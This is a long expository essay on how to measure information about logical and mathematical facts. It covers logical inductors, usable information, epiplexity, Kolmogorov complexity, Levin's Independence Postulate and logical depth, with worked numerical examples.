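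When no quick method can predict which sentences are true, a logical inductor's prices approach the frequency of true sentences. An endless list of sentences, each of which will eventually be proved or disproved, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences is p in the whole list and in every endless selection from it that one could make quickly using the inductor's prices. The inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. For example, if the nth sentence states that a particular, extremely remote digit of pi is a 7, and no quick method can predict these digits, the price approaches 0.1. The same applies to the other nine values, so the entropy of that digit on day n approaches the 3.32 bits that seemed sensible for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

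A related theorem covers lists in which the proportion of true sentences never converges. In one example, the first sentence says that a certain remote digit is even, the next ten all say this of another digit, the next hundred say it of a third, and so on. If a hundred true sentences come in a row, a reasoner who gave each of them 0.5 looks badly calibrated, although 0.5 was the right probability for anyone who couldn't predict the digit. The inductor's prices approach 0.5 in this case too. To detect that the hundred sentences are either all true or all false, we need the prices of conjunctions as well as the prices of the separate sentences.

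### Mutual information from one day's prices

Let φ and ψ be two sentences. A logical inductor has prices for both, for their negations and for the four conjunctions "φ and ψ", "φ and not ψ", "not φ and ψ" and "not φ and not ψ". On any day n, we can put these prices into Shannon's formula:

Iₙ(φ;ψ) = Σ Pₙ(a and b) log₂ [ Pₙ(a and b) / (Pₙ(a) Pₙ(b)) ]

Here a is φ or its negation, and b is ψ or its negation. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a definition of entropy or dependence for a logical inductor's prices, so this is the standard formula applied directly to those prices.

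In an example from David Corfield's comments on Yuan's article, someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend then points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test, and Corfield gives a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing. Learning that it passes raises the probability that it is right from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If an inductor's prices matched these probabilities, they would be 0.5 for "right and passes", 0 for "right and fails", 0.1 for "wrong and passes" and 0.4 for "wrong and fails". The mutual information between the formula being right and its passing the test would then be about 0.61 bits.

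The calculation works because the four prices add up to 1 and agree with the prices of the separate sentences. A logical inductor's prices need not meet these conditions on any given day. Suppose that φ, ψ and their negations each have a price of 0.5, but each of the four conjunctions has a price of 0.2. Every term in the sum is then 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25), so the total is about −0.26 bits. Shannon mutual information is never negative, so the result has no sensible meaning.

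Formulas that are equivalent in Shannon's theory also give different answers for these prices:

- The sum above gives −0.26 bits.
- H(ψ) − H(ψ|φ) gives −0.06 bits.
- H(φ) + H(ψ) − H(φ,ψ) gives 0.14 bits.

The sum can also be too high. If the four conjunctions each have a price of 0.3, the sum is about 0.32 bits, even though the prices give no evidence that φ and ψ are related.

Traders would eventually correct such prices. Exactly one of the four conjunctions is true, so a trader who buys one share of each for a total of 80 cents is certain to end up with shares worth $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we can quickly list sets of sentences, each containing exactly one true sentence, then the total price of the nth set on day n approaches 1 as n grows. They prove a similar result for other linear relationships between sentences, so the difference between the price of φ and the total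 price of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" also shrinks towards zero. Any negative values of mutual information must therefore shrink towards zero, as long as the separate prices stay away from 0.

But the theorems don't give a day by which this happens. They also show that we can change all the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. For example, if we set every price on day 23 to zero, traders still can't make unlimited profits, but the formula is undefined for that day. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about the figure for any particular day.

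One repair is to divide the four conjunction prices by their total and recalculate the separate probabilities from the result. The mutual information is then never negative. In the example, each conjunction goes from 0.2 to 0.25 and the mutual information is 0 bits. However, the recalculated probability of φ may differ from the inductor's own price, which may well be better. If the conjunction prices are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the repair raises the probability of φ from 0.5 to 0.625.

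Garrabrant and colleagues met the same difficulty when they defined the expected value of an unknown number between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long computation. If the range is divided into intervals and their midpoints or endpoints are added up, weighted by price, the total can exceed 1, because an inductor may give high prices to several intervals before its prices reflect that the number has only one value. They instead used prices for "the number is greater than i/k", which always give a result between 0 and 1. A measure of entropy for logical inductors would need a similar device.

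### Sequences of related sentences

The inductor's guarantees are stronger for long lists of sentences than for single pairs. In the discussion of Yuan's article, Benson-Tilsen considers two lists, φ₁, φ₂, … and ψ₁, ψ₂, …, about different kinds of mathematical object. The sentences are hard to decide, but φₙ and ψₙ are usually both true or both false. A logical inductor learns this connection, so its prices for φₙ and ψₙ on day n approach each other, except where a difference between them predicts the truth more accurately.

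Suppose, for example, that "φₙ and ψₙ" and "neither φₙ nor ψₙ" are each pseudorandom with frequency 0.4, and that the other two conjunctions are each pseudorandom with frequency 0.1. The prices of the four conjunctions on day n then approach these frequencies, and the mutual information approaches 0.28 bits.

These are the same numbers as for the conjectures A and B, where nothing favoured 0.28 bits over 0 bits or 1 bit. For the two lists, 0.28 is preferable because a market whose prices implied 0 bits or 1 bit would repeat the same error, which a trader could exploit. Any logical inductor for which the lists are pseudorandom will end up with 0.28 bits, so the figure describes how often the sentences agree and is no longer just one reasoner's opinion.

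The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies in mathematics take the form of two lists that match item by item. Benson-Tilsen replied that if human mathematicians have a procedure for repeatedly making accurate guesses, a trader could presumably use it too. The inductor's probabilities would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. This partly answers the objection, because the procedure can be any that runs quickly enough. But traders correct errors through repeated bets, so a connection that matters only once, such as the one between the Geometrization conjecture and the Poincaré conjecture, may never give them enough chances to correct the probabilities.

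The same method applies to an inductor's beliefs about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. Suppose an inductor is undecided about φ today and thinks its probability for φ a year from now is equally likely to be above or below 0.5. If its current probability for φ is 0.9 conditional on the first case and 0.1 conditional on the second, the mutual information between φ and its later opinion is about 0.53 bits. This is how much it expects to learn about φ from a year of calculation. Measuring information this way extends Good's idea to calculations that nobody has done yet.

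### Conditioning and thinking again

We can tell a logical inductor that Y is 1 in two ways. We can condition its existing prices on Y being 1, or we can add "Y is 1" to the theorems it receives and let it keep running. TsviBT meant the second.

Conditional prices come from the usual ratio:

Pₙ(φ|ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ)

Garrabrant and colleagues cap this ratio at 1, because an inductor may temporarily price a conjunction above one of its parts. If "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents on day 17 and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would be 12. They prove that the conditional prices still form a logical inductor for the original axioms together with ψ. An inductor can therefore add new axioms by conditioning and keep all its long-run properties.

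But if ψ is already a theorem, adding it to the axioms doesn't change what can be proved, so the conditional prices and the original prices are both logical inductors for the same theory. They agree in the limit on every sentence that can be proved or disproved, but the result about conditional prices doesn't bound how far apart they are on a given day. It therefore doesn't determine how much more confident in φ we should be today because of ψ.

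Conditioning also fails to reproduce the exclusive-or result. Calculating the conditional price of "Z is 0" given "Y is 1" uses two prices that the inductor already has and involves no further work on X. If those prices treat X and Y as independent fair coins, Y carries 0 bits about Z, as in Shannon's theory.

Adding "Y is 1" to the theorems might do better, since some traders may use it to improve their bets on Z. But nothing guarantees they will by any particular day, and we can't make the inductor spend more time on X. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't choose which questions to spend computing time on. The 0.28 bits in TsviBT's example come entirely from such a choice, so a logical inductor on its own is not the predictor he described.

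Corfield regretted this limitation because, for him, one of the most interesting parts of the subject is what gives a mathematician a reasoned belief in a conjecture. Shulman asked whether the limitation is a defect of this algorithm or more fundamental. He suggested that if no algorithm could search for evidence about a chosen statement, there would be no way to tell in advance whether two mathematical statements are related. A predictor would then have to obtain the result of X before it could find out that X is informative about Y.

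## Information relative to a class of limited observers

TsviBT's definition of logical information needs one particular predictor, and no known algorithm behaves as he describes. Cryptographers and machine learning researchers avoid choosing a single predictor by fixing a class of observers, such as all algorithms that finish in a reasonable time, and asking how well the best observer in the class can do.

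### Pseudorandomness and computational entropy

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program G that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, whereas a truly random string of the same length has an entropy of a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could tell the two kinds of string apart by running G on every seed and checking whether the string appears, but no real computer could try that many seeds.

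To make this precise, cryptographers consider tests. A test D reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the generator's strings and for truly random ones:

advantage of D = |Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

Here s is a random seed of k bits and u is a random string as long as the output. G is pseudorandom if the advantage of every polynomial-time test shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ, for every constant c, as k grows. Andrew Yao showed in *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions* (1982) that G is pseudorandom exactly when no polynomial-time algorithm that has read the beginning of the output can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

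Pseudorandom strings can therefore replace random ones in almost any fast program. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that makes random choices. If it ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom choices, timing it would be a fast way to tell the strings apart, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness.

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby extended the idea to amounts of entropy in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (1999). A source has computational entropy, or pseudoentropy, of at least m bits if there is a source with Shannon entropy of at least m bits that no efficient test can distinguish from it. The generator's output therefore has computational entropy of about a million bits, although its Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. The two differ only because the observer's computation is limited, which is also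 the only reason we are unsure of a remote digit of pi.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Håstad and his co-authors proved that any such function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. Modern cryptography and all results about pseudorandom generators depend on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the tests with predictive models. An observer wants to predict Y and may or may not see X. A model f takes a value x, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. We write f[x](y) for the probability that f assigns to y when its input is x.

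A predictive family V is a set of such models that meets one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some model in V ever predicts with a distribution P, then V also contains a model that predicts with P whatever its input is, including ∅. In other words, the observer is always free to ignore X. The definitions are then:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of log₂ (1/f[x](y)) that models in V can achieve

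H_V(Y) = the lowest average of log₂ (1/f[∅](y)) that models in V can achieve

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information, from X to Y. The arrow is there because the information from Y to X may differ. Optional ignorance ensures that usable information is never negative, and it is zero if X and Y are independent.

If V contains every possible function, the best model is the true conditional distribution, and usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Smaller families give other familiar measures. For example, suppose each model predicts Y with a normal distribution of variance 1/2 whose mean is a linear function of x. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a prediction is its squared error plus a constant. Usable information is then the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance that linear regression on X explains.

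For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X². Since X determines Y, their mutual information is the full entropy of Y, about 0.92 bits. But the best-fitting straight line is flat, so R² is 0 and X carries no usable information about Y for the linear family. Squaring X first raises R² to 1, so processing can create usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information.

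Xu and colleagues introduce the idea with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Suppose an army is equally likely to attack or retreat, and a long message reveals which. The army encrypts the message with RSA, a scheme in which anyone may have the encryption key but only the recipient has the decryption key. An analyst with the encryption key and unlimited time could recover the text, so the encrypted message and the army's decision share 1 bit of mutual information.

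Now let V be a family of models that can interpret ordinary language but cannot break RSA. Given the encrypted message, they can do no better than assign 0.5 to each decision. The conditional V-entropy is still about 1 bit, so the usable information is about 0. If the best model assigns the right decision a probability of 0.95 once it has the decrypted text, the conditional V-entropy falls to log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits. The usable information is then about 0.93 bits, although decryption does not increase the mutual information.

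This result depends on which models V leaves out. If the army always uses the same keys, a fast function with the private key built in can decrypt its messages. A family of all fast functions would contain that function, so the encrypted message would carry almost a full bit of usable information even though nobody knows which function to use. Finzi and colleagues object more generally that V limits how long a model takes to make a prediction but not how long it takes someone to find the model.

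### Estimating usable information from samples

A practical advantage of usable information is that we can estimate it from data. Given N samples, we find the models in V that predict those samples best, with and without X, and subtract their average penalties. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of all the probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

error ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

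R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its models can fit random noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.05B. Estimates of mutual information are harder to trust when the data have many dimensions. Estimates from one popular method can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for batches of 64 samples.

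Xu and colleagues tried to recover the order of video frames. They used 10,000 videos of 20 frames each, showing two handwritten digits moving with some randomness. The predictive family was a type of neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel. They estimated how much usable information each frame gives about every other frame, then linked the frames in the tree with the highest total. The tree put all 20 frames in the right order.

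They then repeated this with videos in which the digits move by a deterministic rule. Every pair of frames now has the same mutual information, so Shannon's measure cannot recover their order. Usable information still recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart. This is close to what a measure of logical dependence should do, since only computation connects the frames and the measure is higher when that computation is shorter. However, the estimates were more erratic than with random motion because the network tended to overfit.

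An estimate of information for one family of models may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues tested representations of personal data designed to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one family. In one case, a small neural network from another family still recovered the attribute, scoring 0.857 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, compared observers on a much larger scale, using over six million product listings from the online marketplace Etsy. They had the language model GPT-5-mini decide which listings to select, then trained pairs of smaller models to predict its decisions, one given the listing and one not. Listings created after the release of ChatGPT carried 0.143 bits more usable information about these decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a separate study,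 the information that people could use changed little or not at all.

The decisions in this study are outputs of a program that reads the listing, so apart from any randomness in the program, a listing determined the decision in both periods. The change between periods was in how easily another model could predict the output.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn to do so. Finzi and colleagues separate the two using the shortest description of the data that a time-limited observer could use. The description has two parts: a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data given those probabilities. P must be able to calculate a probability and to generate a sample within a time limit T.

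Let |P| be the length of the program in bits, and let P* be the program that minimises the total:

|P| + E[log₂ (1/P(X))]

The epiplexity of X is the length of the best program P*, S_T(X) = |P*|. The time-bounded entropy of X is the average number of bits needed to encode X using that program, H_T(X) = E[log₂ (1/P*(X))]. Here E is the average over the possible values of X. In machine learning, X is usually a whole dataset.

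Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program for a fair coin might take 50 bits, and encoding the tosses with it would take another 10,000 bits. A program for a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads might take 60 bits, but the tosses would then take only about 4,690 bits. If no other program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 60 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 4,690 bits. A longer program would be better only if it shortened the encoding of the tosses by more than its own extra length.

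Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as possible. A simple repeating pattern is low in both. High epiplexity requires regularities that take a long program to describe.

This definition counts the length that a private key adds to a program, but not the time spent finding the key. It does count training time when the program is a recipe for training a neural network, because the program has to carry out the training within the limit. Finzi and colleagues rely on this when they measure epiplexity in practice.

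Their theorem on pseudorandom generators connects these definitions with cryptography. Suppose that G turns k random bits into n bits, and that no polynomial-time test has an advantage above ε. Then for any polynomial time limit:

n − 2 − nε < H_T(G(s)) ≤ n + c

S_T(G(s)) ≤ c + nε

Here c is a constant. The output has nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, although its Shannon entropy is at most k.

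The proof builds a test from any program P that compresses the generator's output. Each string that P describes in at most n − t bits has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾ under P, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking whether a string is one of them is a fast test, so the generator's output is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Summing these bounds over t = 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε bits on average.

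Much less is known about data with high epiplexity. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as log n. They acknowledge that this is very modest compared with their estimates for natural data. The proof also doesn't identify any such source.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and describe a trained network by how it was trained. In their simpler method, prequential coding, a sender encodes each training example using the current network, then trains the network on that example. A receiver who starts with the same network can decode each example, train on it too, and end up with the same trained network. The total code therefore describes both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the length of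 the data's code under the final network gives an estimate of the description length of the network alone.

This estimate is the area between the loss curve, which tracks the network's prediction error during training, and the curve's final level. If the network encodes five successive examples in 5, 3, 2.5, 2.1 and 2 bits as it trains, and the final network would encode each in 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 4.6 bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss reaches its final level almost at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

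The method is only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and nothing guarantees that a program of the estimated length runs within the time limit. A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network. Given the student's current predictions, a sender can specify each example in about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. The total is the length of an actual code for the student, with a known running time.

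Requential coding is typically 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger than requential ones, but the two methods rank datasets in much the same order, especially datasets of a similar kind. Comparisons between datasets are therefore more reliable than the estimated amounts. Finzi and colleagues used requential coding and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to compare web text, chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, although they contained the most information in total, and over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

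### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use these measures to resolve three conflicts between information theory and experience. The first concerns the rule that deterministic processing cannot create information. A pseudorandom generator is a counterexample for time-bounded entropy, which it raises from about k bits to about n. To see whether processing can also create structure, they study elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and at every step a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible update rules.

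They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its random starting state, using a dataset of 100 million tokens. Given the starting state, the result is a logical fact, and its Shannon entropy is zero under every rule. The two new measures nevertheless differed greatly between rules:

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
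| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as training continued. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much a limited observer can learn from its outputs.

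The second conflict concerns the order of data. In Shannon's theory, a pair of quantities contains the same total information whichever one we learn first. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from Lichess in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Inferring the moves from the position is much harder than working out the position from the moves, which is straightforward. The position-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity when there was enough computation, but the formats did not differ at small budgets.

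They then trained the models further on two other tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the position-first model was significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this model had been forced to learn more about positions. Their explanation is plausible, but a benefit on one of two tasks is limited evidence that epiplexity predicts what will be useful elsewhere. They also stress that epiplexity does not guarantee such a benefit.

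The third conflict arises from the idea that a model trained to match data can learn nothing beyond the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the name the detective reveals, a reader has to work out who did it, but the author may have chosen the murderer before writing the clues.

They tested this by running rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hiding some of the starting cells from the model. A short program is enough to produce such data, but predicting them well requires inferring the hidden cells. The amount of training needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, h, as we would expect if the model were checking all 2ʰ possibilities. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h.

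More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, models with small budgets learned more about the patterns that move along the row and collide as their budgets grew. Above a certain budget, a model that computed the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. The best description then became much shorter and the epiplexity dropped. The same deterministic outputs can therefore contain more structure for a weaker observer than for a stronger one.

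### Structure without a subject

Epiplexity measures how much a model learns, but not what it learns about. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) make this distinction in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, which proposes a way to measure how much a system learns per joule of energy. Their ideal measure is the mutual information between the system's internal state and a variable Z that describes its environment. When Z is unavailable, they recommend epiplexity as a practical substitute, without assuming that it equals the mutual information. They consider the results comparable only within a given benchmark.

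For logical facts, this substitute omits the relation we need between the system's model and the fact. If Z is a theorem, its mutual information with the system's state is still zero. The model may have high epiplexity, but epiplexity doesn't measure whether any of the model's structure bears on the theorem.

### Single theorems

All these measures are averages over many possible cases. A pseudorandom generator needs a random seed, because if everyone knew the seed was 42, a test could compare each string with the output for 42. Usable information needs a joint distribution of X and Y, and epiplexity needs a distribution of possible data. A single theorem has only one truth value, so there is nothing to average over.

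Usable information is then zero, however limited the observers are. Suppose X and Y are logical facts with fixed values x and y. Some model in V predicts y best after seeing x. By optional ignorance, V also contains a model that makes the same prediction without seeing x. Seeing x therefore does not improve the prediction, and I_V(X→Y) = 0. The definition uses whichever model turns out to be best, and for a single question a model can be best just by favouring the right answer.

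Epiplexity has a similar problem. A program that always answers "true" is about as long as one that always answers "false", both run almost instantly, and one of them correctly answers whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The total information in that answer is therefore a small constant that depends on the programming language, not on the difficulty of the problem. Finzi and colleagues also show that a natural definition of time-limited structure for one long string, instead of a distribution, assigns every string at most the same constant amount of structure. This is because a single interpreter with a time limit can serve as the model for all of them.

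There is a version of usable information for individual cases. Frey and Ethayarajh use it to score single listings, and define it as:

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the model in V that predicts best on average with the input, and g is the one that predicts best without it. The quantity is calculated like the gain on the true output in TsviBT's list, but with two trained models in place of the predictor.

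But g and g′ are the best models for a whole distribution of cases, and Frey and Ethayarajh point out that the same case will generally score differently if it comes from another distribution. To measure how much information Zhang's bound on prime gaps gives about the twin prime conjecture, we would have to choose a population of similar pairs of statements. The pairs could be results about primes, or bounds and conjectures from all of number theory, and the two choices could give different answers.

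## Information as length of description

Algorithmic information theory assigns an amount of information to a single object, without requiring a choice of a population of similar cases. The object can be anything we can write as a finite string of bits, such as a text, a genome or a list of answers to mathematical questions. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the theory independently in the 1960s.

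### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. The usual definition, which Finzi and colleagues adopt, allows only programs that encode their own length, so that the computer can detect where they end.

A very short program can print a million zeros, but a sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the sequence itself, because there are too few short programs to describe most sequences. Fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a description at least c bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The complexity of a string is never much greater than its length, since a program can contain the whole string and print it.

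If strings come from a distribution with a short description, their average complexity K is close to the distribution's entropy, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains. But K also gives each individual string a value, whether or not any distribution produced it.

The value depends on the programming language, but only by a limited amount. If we put a translator in front of every program for one computer, the programs will run on another. A string's complexities on the two computers therefore differ by at most the length of a translator, however long the string is. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett says this length is typically a few thousand bits for simple computers. In the discussion after his talk, someone asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever the user presses H. Bennett replied that even this computer would differ from a simple one by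 no more than the information in the genome. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann objected that anyone interested in short messages has to fix the language beforehand.

A truth value is only one bit long. As with epiplexity, a program as short as "print 1" gives the right answer for any true statement, so any figure we calculate for two truth values will depend mostly on the choice of programming language.

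### Algorithmic mutual information

The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits we save by describing them together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y. Suppose x is 1,000 coin tosses, and y repeats the first 600 of them and adds 400 new ones. Each string has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, the pair has about 1,400, and the mutual information is about 600 bits. Up to a constant, the mutual information is also the number of bits we save in describing y if we already have the shortest program for x.

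Processing x cannot noticeably increase the information it contains about y. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Leonid Levin with first observing that this law holds for individual strings as well as on average.

If X and Y are random strings with a joint distribution P, the average algorithmic mutual information is close to Shannon's, but the two can differ when P is complicated. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, give the bounds, which hold up to a constant:

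I(X;Y) − K(P) ≤ average of I(x:y) ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(P)

For example, suppose X and Y are both certain to equal the same 1,000-bit string, which has no shorter description. Their Shannon mutual information is 0 because neither can vary, but their algorithmic mutual information is about 1,000 bits. Under the algorithmic measure, two things can therefore be dependent even if each has only one possible value, which a measure for logical facts must allow.

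### Digits of pi and answers to the halting problem

Unfortunately, most of the logical facts that interest us are outputs of short programs. We can describe the first n digits of pi by giving the number n, which takes slightly more than log₂ n bits, and a fixed program that computes pi. The first million digits take about 3.3 million bits to write out in binary, but their complexity is a constant plus a little over 20 bits.

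The mutual information of two strings cannot exceed the complexity of either by more than a constant. The first n digits of pi and the first n digits of e therefore share at most about log n bits. These bits reflect only the strings' common length and have nothing to do with pi or e. If we know n, the mutual information is a constant.

Swapping every 0 and 1 in the binary digits of pi gives a string that anyone with the original digits can write down immediately, while anyone else has to compute pi. But the two strings also share only about log n bits, so the measure doesn't distinguish this pair from pi and e.

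The halting problem is to determine which programs eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, but if we put all programs in order, a list of whether each of the first n halts contains little information. According to Levin's *Forbidden Information*, Janis Barzdin noticed in 1968 that we can recover the whole list if we know which of the halting programs is the slowest. We run that program until it stops and run all the others for the same number of steps. Any program still running will never stop.

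Picking out one program from n takes log₂ n bits, so a million answers compress to about 20 bits, or roughly 40 if we also have to specify n. Although this short description exists, no general method can find the slowest program.

Chaitin's number Omega contains the same answers in a much denser form. It is the probability that a computer halts if coin tosses determine its program, so each halting program p contributes 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. If we know the first n bits of Omega, we can determine which programs of at most n bits halt. We run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt until the total reaches the number these bits represent. Any program of at most n bits that is still running will never halt, because its contribution would take the total above Omega.

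The first n bits of Omega are enough to determine whether each program of up to n bits halts, and there can be almost 2ⁿ programs of that length. Bennett describes Omega's digits as a maximally compressed form of the information needed to solve the halting problem. Any program that outputs the first n bits must be at least n − c bits long, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

For two lists of theorems, algorithmic mutual information measures little more than the overlap between the statements, because a short program given the statements can verify them by searching for proofs. If we add the first proof that such a search finds for each theorem, the lists share no more information than the statements do, apart from a constant, even when two proofs use the same long lemma. Proofs by human mathematicians can share more, because they also contain choices of wording and notation.

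### Forbidden information

Levin asks whether anything other than computation could supply information about arithmetic. A completion of Peano arithmetic labels every statement of arithmetic true or false in a way that is consistent with the axioms. Gödel proved that no algorithm can produce one if the axioms are consistent. But he thought mathematicians might still be able to answer every clear yes-or-no question by recognising the truth of new axioms.

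His theorem leaves this possibility open, since some tasks that no algorithm can do are easy by other means. For example, rolling dice can generate ever longer strings that don't compress to half their length, which no algorithm can do without random numbers. Levin also describes an artificial theory that no algorithm can complete, but that someone could complete with 99% probability by choosing axioms at random from a list of pairs.

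Levin proves that any completion of Peano arithmetic, even one that covers only n-bit statements, has nearly n bits of mutual information with the opening digits of a particular number of the same type as Omega. A random string has k bits of information about this number with probability about 2⁻ᵏ, and no algorithm can increase that information. The probability that a randomised algorithm will answer all n-bit statements consistently therefore falls roughly as 2⁻ⁿ.

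We might not be able to extract the password from a completion, because for some completions, computing the number's first n digits still requires about n further bits of information. Levin explains that we would also need to know the complexity of the completion. Two strings can therefore have high mutual information even when one is little help in computing the other.

To extend the result from algorithms to everything else, Levin proposes the Independence Postulate. Let X be a sequence that we can define with an n-bit mathematical statement, and let Y be a sequence that we can locate in the physical world with k bits of instructions, such as an internet address. Then, for some small constant c:

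I(X:Y) < k + n + c

Suppose it takes 2,000 bits to define the list of true statements of arithmetic and 500 bits to specify where a library is. The Independence Postulate then implies that the library has less than 2,500 + c bits of information about that list, however many books it contains. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies the postulate to a mathematical library in this way. According to *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), the postulate also implies that no completion of Peano arithmetic is physically obtainable, though Levin doesn't fully specify what that means. People's and machines' beliefs are physical records too, so the bound should also apply to them.

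Levin accepts that nobody can prove the postulate. He argues that we explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and neither kind can increase information about a mathematical target. An unlimited source of such information would have to be an elementary process with no further explanation. He compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat.

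The postulate doesn't limit how many theorems mathematicians can prove, nor does it measure what they gain by proving them. A library can contain millions of proved theorems, but they all follow from a few axioms, so together they carry almost no algorithmic information about arithmetic. The postulate limits only what mathematicians could learn beyond such proofs.

### Limits on running time

Time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Unlike K, it is computable, because we can run every program up to a given length for t steps and see what it prints. We can measure how much x helps us describe y as Kᵗ(y) − Kᵗ(y|x), but Janzing and Schölkopf note that the result may change if we swap x and y.

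This measure distinguishes the two pairs that involve pi. If the time limit is long enough to copy n digits but too short to compute them, having the binary digits of pi saves almost n bits in describing the swapped digits. It presumably saves nothing in describing the digits of e, since nobody knows how to use pi's digits for that.

It can also detect a lemma that two proofs share. Suppose each proof is 10,000 bits long, the lemma takes up 6,000 of those bits, and the time limit is too short to find any part of either proof by searching. A program for the second proof can copy the lemma from the first, which saves about 6,000 bits. The saving remains after mathematicians have proved both theorems, whereas Shannon's mutual information falls to zero.

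However, the figure describes two particular proofs, and the second theorem may have another proof that doesn't need the lemma. The figure also depends on the time limit, because the saving disappears if there is enough time to find the second proof from scratch. A time limit makes no difference for single truth values, since "print 1" runs quickly.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth (*Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, 1988) measures running time instead of length. In his view, a message can be valuable because it saves the receiver from repeating a long computation, even if a short program could produce the message.

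*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes several of Bennett's attempts to define logical depth. The first was the running time of the shortest program for a string. But suppose the shortest program has 1,000 bits and runs for a billion steps, while another has 1,003 bits and runs for a thousand steps. The string is then easy to produce with three more bits. Bennett's second version therefore considers all programs within s bits of the shortest.

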